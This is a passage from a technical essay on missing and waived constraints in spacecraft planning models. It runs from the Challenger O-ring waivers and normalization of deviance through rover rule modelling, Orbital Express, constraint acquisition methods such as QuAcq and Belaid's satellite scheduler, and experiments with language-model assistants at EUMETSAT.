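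The records are also unclear about which leak test the waivers depended on. Marshall's entry for 51-F cites a test at 100 pounds per square inch, but Mulloy testified that the 200-pound test was a substantial part of his reasoning. The Commission's list of flights also gives 200 for that flight's nozzle joints. A modeller who relied on Marshall's entry would probably have attached the wrong condition to the waiver.

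People even disagreed about what a launch constraint was. Mulloy said it required him to present the latest data at the review before each flight and show that the damage was within previous experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, took it to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. The Commission described one as a safety issue serious enough to justify not launching. A modeller would have written a different rule for each meaning.

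### Who knew about the waivers

Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it. NASA's later *Technical Authority Process* limits when an engineer with authority over a requirement may also decide whether to waive it, citing the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston, but Marshall did not. According to the Commission, Arnold Aldrich (who ran the programme office), Jesse Moore (the head of space flight at NASA headquarters) and Gene Thomas (the launch director) did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. Thiokol's officials also denied knowing that a formal constraint existed, although the company's letters cited the number of the report that contained it.

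Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the erosion. Moore had heard about the damage on 51-B at a review on 2 July, eight days before the recorded date of the constraint, and left believing that the higher test pressure had dealt with it. Headquarters received a much fuller briefing on erosion in August. Senior managers could have known about the damage without knowing that Marshall had imposed a formal launch constraint because of it.

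The record then became wrong as well as incomplete. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close its reports on the erosion problem, although engineers were still looking for a fix. Russell told the Commission that he had proposed the closure because Marshall had asked him to. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said this was a mistake and that the constraint had remained in force and been waived again. But the records for Challenger's last flight contained neither a waiver nor an open constraint.

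The joint that failed on Challenger's last flight was a field joint, whereas the constraint concerned nozzle joints. Enforcing the constraint would still have kept Challenger on the ground, because nobody had solved the nozzle joint problem.

A temperature limit might also have stopped the launch, but the official launch criteria did not include one for the O-rings. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Their managers reversed that recommendation after NASA challenged it, and the rings were at about 31 degrees (−1 °C) at launch. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. That morning an ice inspection team had measured about 8 degrees (−13 °C) on the surface of one booster, but did not report it because no launch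 criterion covered surface temperature.

### An assumption left out of a waiver

An earlier waiver on the same boosters shows that an approver can have an unwritten condition in mind. The shuttle's rules required most critical systems to survive the failure of one part. Tests had shown that the field joints bent open under pressure, which could leave the secondary O-ring unable to seal. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying that O-ring as a dependable backup, so the joints needed a waiver. Headquarters approved it in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

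Glynn Lunney, who then ran the programme office and was involved in the approval, testified that he had expected the backup to work in most cases and to fail only if the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical parts mentioned this assumption. A modeller reading them would not have known that the fit of each joint mattered to the people who had accepted the risk.

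Most of Marshall's and Thiokol's problem reports also kept the previous classification, which listed the field joints as having a backup. One of Marshall's systems still used it five weeks after the accident.

### How exceptions became the working standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger accident. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that in the thirteenth month of her research she examined three of the most controversial actions that the Commission had treated as rule violations, and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on her work by the consultancy Aerossurance, gives the waivers as an example and says they were part of a formal process that the Commission had misunderstood.

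Vaughan concluded in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the accident resulted from a mistake. Engineers would find a sign of danger, formally acknowledge it, study it, and decide that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew and returned. When they found more damage, they compared it with what they had accepted last time, so the standard moved without anyone deciding to abandon the original one. She called this process the "normalization of deviance". The decisions about the O-rings show several steps of it:

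| Flight | What engineers found | What managers accepted for later flights |
|---|---|---|
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of a primary ring in a field joint | Erosion up to a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed two primary rings in field joints and heated a secondary | A repeat of this damage, because exposure would be brief and there was a second ring |
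| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring had never sealed, and the secondary had eroded | Erosion of a secondary ring up to a predicted 0.075 inches, because a ring that had lost 0.125 had sealed in tests |

The Commission had noticed the same drift but judged it more harshly. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared it to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more willing to take the risk again.

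Critics object that Vaughan makes the accident look like the unavoidable product of an organisation. People chose this joint design and kept flying it after engineers warned them that it was dangerous, when they could have stopped. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *History As Cause* (2003), also traced the loss of a second shuttle partly to NASA's history, but insisted that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions.

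Critics also argue that following procedure does not rule out misconduct, since a manager can fill out the proper form to approve something he knows is reckless. Marshall also broke procedure by not reporting the constraint to Houston. Vaughan's account is consistent with some of this. The Commission found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents and that staff disagreed about which ones applied. In 1983 the programme office had also stopped requiring Marshall to report most of its problems. A manager could therefore have broken a rule while honestly believing that he was following them all.

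Both sides agree that the limit people used in practice had moved. A planner that learned its limits from past operations could repeat this process automatically. Suppose a rover's planner uses the temperature of the coldest successful drive, currently −40 °C, as its limit. A waiver allows a drive at −42 °C, it goes well, and the limit becomes −42 °C. Another waiver then allows −45 °C. Every success can lower the limit, but nothing raises it again until a drive fails. It would be safer to set the limit from tests and require a separate decision to change it.

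Even a fixed limit covers only the quantities that somebody thought to include. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Wear believed the conditions were within what he called the "data base" of earlier flights, because a shuttle had survived a cold launch the year before. Thiokol's engineers pointed out that no flight had been as cold as this one would be. Under questioning, Wear agreed that NASA had no such experience. A waiver that limited erosion depth would have stopped the launch only if it also limited temperature.

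### Two ways to model a waived rule wrongly

Suppose that a flight rule forbids a rover to drive in the dark. Let A mean that the rover is driving and B that it is dark. The written rule is that A and B are never true together:

¬(A ∧ B)

Operators often obtain waivers for short evening drives, on condition that the motors are warm (C) and a controller is watching the telemetry (W). The rule they actually apply is:

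(A ∧ B) → (C ∧ W)

A modeller can get this wrong by encoding only the written rule, or by noticing that the rover often drives in the dark and leaving the rule out. The table shows how each model would treat a drive in the dark:

| Conditions during the drive | Written rule only | No rule | Rule as applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors warm, controller watching | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Motors warm, nobody watching | Reject | Accept | Reject |
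| Motors cold, controller watching | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Motors cold, nobody watching | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The written rule gives the wrong answer in one row, where it is too strict and the mission loses a useful drive. A model that only omitted constraints would accept every safe plan, but the model with this rule does not. Without the rule, the model gives the wrong answer in three rows, and the mission might lose its rover in any of them.

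The first error can easily lead to the second. If the planner keeps rejecting drives that the project has approved, users will want to turn the check off. MAPGEN would have allowed this through a function for disabling rules, but the function was never built. With the check off, the planner also accepts drives with cold motors and nobody watching. Users are likely to leave it off if they expect another waiver the next week.

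Perseverance's operators faced a milder version of this problem when they had to override an outdated camera rule by hand. Updates to the planning tool lagged by a month or two, so a waiver lasting only a few days could expire before the software reflected it.

### When the exception needs a person

An onboard planner can check whether the motors are warm, but it cannot make a controller watch the drive. If no controller is ever watching, no drive in the dark can meet both conditions, so the applied rule is the same as the written one. The onboard planner should therefore keep the ban on driving in the dark, even if ground staff routinely approve exceptions.

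A modeller might instead delete W because the software can't evaluate it. That would leave (A ∧ B) → C, which would allow a drive with warm motors and nobody watching. The model would appear to include the waiver but would lack one of the two conditions that made the drive acceptable.

Telling the rover that a controller is on duty would not solve the problem on Mars, because radio signals take between about three and 22 minutes to travel each way. If the delay is ten minutes and a motor starts to overheat at the start of a ten-minute drive, the controller's command to stop will arrive at least ten minutes after the drive has ended. Even an alert controller could stop the drive in time only if the one-way delay were less than five minutes.

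The team could replace the controller with an onboard monitor that stops the rover when a motor draws too much current. But this would be a new condition, and someone with authority over the rule would have to approve it. An experienced controller might also be watching for wheel slip, an odd temperature trend, or something she would recognise but could not easily describe. If the waiver's only condition is "controller to monitor", the modeller has to ask her what would make her stop the drive.

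For drives planned on the ground, the safest approach is to keep the written rule in the model and add each waiver as a separate exception. The exception should state its conditions, who approved it, which activities it covers and when it expires. When it expires, the planner should automatically return to the written rule. The team should also count how often it grants the same exception. After six waivers in a row, someone who did not grant them should decide whether to change the rule or start enforcing it.

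## Recovering missing constraints from checkers, documents and procedures

In most cases so far, people found the missing constraints by reading plans, comparing command sequences or investigating failures. Software can do some of this work if the constraint already exists in a usable form, such as the text of a procedure or the behaviour of a simulator.

### Orbital Express: models generated from text

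Orbital Express, a mission by the US military research agency DARPA, tested servicing satellites in orbit from March to July 2007. One spacecraft, ASTRO, pumped fuel into another, NextSat, and passed it a battery and a computer module. Operations staff sometimes changed the procedures within hours of the deadline for the daily plan, which left little time to rewrite the planner's model by hand. *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that read the procedures and produced models for ASPEN, JPL's planning system.

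Each procedure contained a table of steps listing the action, the person or role responsible, and the expected response and duration. The team copied the table into a spreadsheet, where the program classified each action as a command, a loop or a condition and determined how it would affect power, memory and communications. This was feasible because the procedures used language almost as strict as a programming language. Procedures for the International Space Station relied more on the reader's training and interpretation.

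The designers made the program flag anything it could not interpret. It marked free-form text so that ASPEN would report an error until a modeller dealt with the passage. If a procedure did not supply a value that a command needed, the program inserted an undefined variable so that nobody could use the model by accident. ASPEN also caught badly formed commands, which led the team to correct many procedures.

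These safeguards work only for things the text mentions. If a procedure tells the operator to switch on a heater and then open a cover, the program can model both steps correctly. But if the text does not mention that the operator waits 40 seconds between them, there is nothing to mark, and ASPEN accepts the model without an error.

The duration column can also contain an unstated constraint. The author might enter forty seconds for a heater command that takes two, because she knows the cover needs time to warm. The generated model would then include the wait, but only as part of the command's duration. A modeller who saw from flight data that the command took two seconds would probably correct the figure, which would remove the wait from the model.

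The Orbital Express team often revised durations because nobody knew beforehand exactly how long the new tasks would take. If a fuel transfer was likely to take 20 minutes but could take an hour, the long-term plan reserved an hour. After several transfers, the team could predict the time better and adjusted the model. When a procedure gained a step, the team usually regenerated the model.

The flight director estimated that using ASPEN had shortened the mission by 26 per cent and halved the daily planning staff. Knight and colleagues report that the team sent no misconfigured commands. The generator could not have detected constraints missing from the procedures, and they do not say whether there were any.

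### Learning from accepted and rejected plans

Constraint acquisition methods learn constraints from examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. The programs discussed here start from a list of candidate constraints and use the examples to work out which are real. Conacq, which dates from 2005, learns passively from whatever labelled examples people give it.

For the instrument whose ten-minute recordings need five minutes between them, the candidate constraints might be minimum gaps of two, five and eight minutes, and a limit of four recordings an hour. The operators' usual schedule of four recordings five minutes apart is acceptable, so the eight-minute gap cannot be a real constraint. Six recordings back to back are unacceptable, so at least one of the other three candidates must be real, but this example does not show which. If two recordings three minutes apart are also unacceptable,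 the five-minute gap must be real, because it is the only remaining candidate that this plan breaks.

An archive of past command sequences, like the one EO-1's modellers used, contains mostly plans that operators considered acceptable. Conacq could use these plans to delete candidate constraints but not to confirm any, so both shorter gaps and the hourly limit would remain as candidates.

QuAcq, introduced in 2013, learns constraints by asking a user whether plans it generates are acceptable. Each plan satisfies everything learned so far but breaks at least one candidate constraint. If the user accepts the plan, QuAcq deletes every candidate that the plan breaks. If the user rejects it, QuAcq asks about parts of the plan until it finds the activities responsible and the constraint on them. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2020) presents a version that repeats this until the learned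 constraints are equivalent to the true ones. According to *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021), the number of questions needed to find each constraint grows logarithmically with the number of activities, so doubling the activities adds only a few questions per constraint.

If interactive constraint acquisition stops too soon, the learned constraints may fit every answer so far, but other combinations of candidate constraints might fit equally well. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) calls this premature convergence. Even if the process runs to the end, it can learn only constraints that are on its list of candidates.

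### A satellite scheduler that does not know the rules

*Optimizing Earth Observation Satellite Schedules under Unknown Operational Constraints* (Belaid, 2026) combines this kind of learning with scheduling. The program is given the value of each image and the times when the satellite can see each target, but not the operating rules. It can submit any schedule to a checker, such as a detailed spacecraft simulator, which returns only yes or no. Some of the hidden rules require a minimum separation between two images, because the satellite has to turn and settle. The remaining rule limits how many images the satellite may take within a given period, for example to save power.

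Recovering a missing constraint is harder when the checker is a simulator, because a simulator does not represent rules in the planner's terms and so does not name the broken one. For example, it might report that the power budget ran out between slots 10 and 25, which could mean a limit of two images in any 15 slots or three in any 20.

The program finds the most valuable schedule that satisfies the rules it has learned so far and submits it to the checker. If the checker accepts the schedule, the search ends. If not, the program submits pairs of images from the schedule, each pair by itself, and looks for the largest separation that the checker's answers seem to require. If no pair explains the rejection, the program adds a limit on the number of images. It then schedules again.

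Planners tend to exploit missing constraints, which is useful here because the checker tests each plan before it reaches a spacecraft. The program also avoids queries about rules that would not affect its best schedules.

Belaid works through the method with three images, A, B and C. A is worth 3 points and can go in slots 2 to 4. B is worth 2 and can go in slots 3 to 5, and C is worth 2 and can go in slot 7 or 8. The hidden rules are that A and B must be at least three slots apart, and that any five consecutive slots can contain at most one image.

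| Schedule submitted | Answer | Actual reason | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 3 | Yes | Breaks no rule | It has a starting schedule worth 3 |
| A in 3, B in 4, C in 7 | No | Breaks both rules | It should test pairs |
| A in 2, B in 4 | No | Breaks both rules | A and B must be at least three slots apart |
| A in 2, B in 5 | No | Two images within five slots | A and B must be at least four slots apart |
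| A in 2, C in 7 | Yes | Breaks no rule | It has found its final schedule, worth 5 |

The program drew the wrong conclusion from the fourth answer. A and B were far enough apart but broke the limit on the number of images, and the answer was "no" without a reason. The program therefore learned a spacing rule that was too strict and missed the image limit. It still found the best possible schedule, because the two hidden rules together never allow both A and B.

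The outcome also depended on which of six equally scored schedules the program happened to choose. All six ways to place A and C are worth 5 points, but only three obey the five-slot rule. If the program had put A in slot 3 and C in slot 7, the checker would have rejected the schedule, and under the published procedure the program would then have learned the five-slot rule exactly.

The learned model would be unsafe to use later without the checker. If the scientists withdrew their request for A, the model would allow B in slot 5 and C in slot 7, which breaks the five-slot rule.

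### The results on synthetic schedules

Belaid tested the method on random problems with 10 to 50 images, with 20 problems of each size. About 30 per cent of image pairs had a separation rule, and each problem had one limit on the number of images. For comparison, a simple method scheduled images by priority without knowing the rules, then dropped the least valuable ones until the checker accepted the rest. Another method completed 100 rounds of learning before it scheduled anything.

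The table gives the average shortfall in value, which Belaid calls the gap, compared with a solver that knew all the rules.

| Images | Simple method | Learn first, then schedule | Alternate learning and scheduling | Full schedules checked when alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.0% | 18.5% | 17.7% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 66.3% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| 30 | 68.0% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 14.2 |
| 40 | 73.4% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 16.3 |
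| 50 | 72.7% | 20.3% | 17.9% | 21.3 |

For up to 30 images, alternating reduced the average shortfall from 65–68 per cent of the achievable value to between 17.7 and 35.8 per cent. With 40 or 50 images, the solver given the rules was limited to two minutes and may not have found the best schedule. The true shortfalls for these sizes could therefore be higher than reported, although Belaid describes the reported figures as upper bounds. Comparison with a weaker schedule makes a shortfall look smaller.

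Alternating was not clearly better than learning first. With 50 images it averaged 17.9 per cent against 20.3, but it did better on only six of the 20 problems, and the results varied by more than the difference between the averages. Its main advantage was speed. It took 130 seconds instead of 695 and submitted an average of 21.3 full schedules instead of 100.

Those counts leave out the smaller queries about pairs. Including them, alternating needed 727 answers for 50 images, only about a fifth fewer than the 904 needed when learning first. Belaid expects this many simulator runs to take minutes, which would require a very fast simulator. With Belaid's example of 30-second slots, a 50-image problem covers 75 minutes, so 727 full-length runs would take about 38 days on a real-time testbed like EO-1's.

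The program also learned little of the hidden model, identifying on average between 4 and 10 per cent of the rules exactly. With 50 images, it found about 15 of the roughly 368 rules. It learns at most one rule from each rejected schedule, so after about 20 rejections its model must have lacked nearly 350 rules. Many of those would not have affected that day's best schedule, but they could affect the schedule for a different set of requests.

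### Rules that the checker does not enforce

Belaid assumes that the list of candidates contains every true rule. In the tests, the list guaranteed this by including every separation from two to ten slots for every pair, and values around the true limit on the number of images. A modeller on a real mission would not know even the approximate limit.

The method also needs a checker that already enforces every rule. Suppose the checker is a simulator that does not model how a cold cover can stick, so it accepts plans without the operator's forty-second wait. If the wait is on the list of candidate constraints, the program deletes it as soon as the simulator accepts a plan that breaks it. If the wait is not on the list, the program never tests it. In both cases the finished model lacks the wait, and people may trust the model more because it agrees with the simulator.

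When the checker enforces a rule missing from the list of candidates, it may reject a plan that breaks none of them, which proves that the list is incomplete. But Belaid's procedure can hide this evidence. Suppose three images together overheat the satellite although any two are safe. The procedure would find no pair to explain the rejection. If the schedule also happened to break a candidate limit on the number of images, the procedure would add that limit, which might keep the satellite safe for the moment but would mislead engineers about the cause.

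The method is most promising where a good simulator contains physics missing from the planner's model. Belaid gives the example of a new mission whose team has a simulator but no validated planning model. Rules can change during a mission, as a battery ages or new software alters how long the satellite takes to settle. The study does not cover such changes, because it assumes that the checker is always right and never changes.

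An operator could take the checker's place, since QuAcq was designed to question a user. Like a specialist at a MAPGEN approval meeting, she might recognise a danger she had never thought to list. But 727 questions are a lot for one person, and if she answered each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, her chance of getting them all right would be about one in 1,500. A single mistaken "yes" could delete a real constraint, and *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* notes that active methods, unlike some passive ones, could not handle wrong answers. She might also reject plans only because they looked unfamiliar, and QuAcq would then learn her habits as constraints.

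### Updating models from flight data

Flight data can expose errors that a simulator shares with the planner's model, because the spacecraft's behaviour does not depend on what the modellers assumed. The JPL framework that Vaquero and colleagues describe includes a tool for comparing predictions with flight data. Before a plan runs, the team simulates it many times under different conditions. Afterwards, operators select the simulations that match the events the spacecraft encountered and compare them with its measurements. If the battery charge ended lower than in all the matching simulations, the power model may be wrong.

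Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that an onboard planner can make a weakening subsystem harder to notice. For example, the planner may reschedule tasks when less power is available. The spacecraft still does useful work, so operators have to look closely at its condition to find the fault. The JPL researchers also designed a tool that shows what the planner did and which predictions it relied on.

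A correction to one model also has to reach the others. The framework uses several kinds of model for the same spacecraft, and Vaquero and colleagues found that generating them all automatically from one source was often impractical. They instead assigned a "modeling consistency lead" to approve each change and make sure that the owners of related models update theirs. The lead helps spread constraints that someone has already found, but does not help find missing ones. Deep Space 1, where three groups modelled every subsystem separately, could have benefited from this role.

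Comparing predictions with flight data reveals a missing constraint only if breaking it changes something that the spacecraft measures and the model predicts. Suppose a cover should be allowed to warm before it is opened, but opens normally 49 times out of 50 when cold. The measurements will usually match a model that leaves out the wait. A cold motor might draw extra current each time, which would give a useful warning only if the model predicts the motor's current. Otherwise, the first sign of the missing constraint may be a stuck cover.

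The JPL researchers tried out early designs with users, but did not test whether the designs helped them find missing constraints. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues describe a three-day exercise in which six participants, two from the research team, planned observations for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The participants used click-through prototypes operated by a facilitator. The researchers included an unexpected camera reset to see whether participants would trust the planner's response. Participants compared predictions with the returned data, but the researchers had not hidden a constraint for them to find. The 2023 paper reports another simulation, lasting several days, that also used mock-ups and largely supported the designs.

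### Language models and operations documents

Language models can read less structured text than the Orbital Express program could, including anomaly reports and manuals. EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, has begun trying this because its programmes last for decades and experienced staff leave. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes four experimental assistants for mission control software.

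One of them, Mofie, answers questions from requirements, manuals and past problem reports. It searches for passages similar to the question, and a language model uses them to write the answer. To prepare the documents, the team removed tables and images and had a language model summarise the remaining text. Either step could easily lose an operating constraint. Knight and colleagues had found most of the information they needed in the procedures' tables, and a summary may omit the only sentence describing an exception to a rule.

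Vicente and colleagues judged Mofie's answers to four user queries. Two answers were relevant and helpful. Another gave steps for the wrong system, although the user still found it useful. The last contained invented results that were not in the documents. The evaluation covered only question answering and did not test whether Mofie could find constraints missing from a planning model.

The other assistants carried out tasks. Fiona operated simulators and control systems in response to typed requests, and Alex followed written procedures. Sara read reports of software anomalies and tried to reproduce them on a simulator. Sara comes closest to what a modeller would need, because reproducing a fault under different conditions can show which condition matters. But the paper's three examples concern faults in ground software and simulators, and one only tested whether Sara would recognise a request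 it could not handle. The paper leaves tacit knowledge as an open problem and mentions a proposal for AI assistants to learn it by working alongside experts.

EUMETSAT ran fairly small models on its own computers, so Mofie's mistakes are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. A stronger model might suggest a constraint that no document states, because its training data describes cold mechanisms sticking on other machines. Its suggestions could extend the candidate list that constraint acquisition needs. An engineer would still have to check each suggestion, because a simulator that does not model the hazard would wrongly reject a valid one. The Mars drives that Claude planned in December 2025 did not test this ability either, because JPL used it to plan routes, not to find missing constraints.

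A proper test could use a rule that a mission adopted after an accident. The testers would give the language model only documents from before the accident, ask it what the planner's model lacked, and count both its correct and false suggestions. SOHO would be a good case, if its records survive. The Matra Marconi engineer's e-mail contained the rule about Gyro A, and the edited procedure broke it, so a language model given both would have had the information needed to find the conflict.
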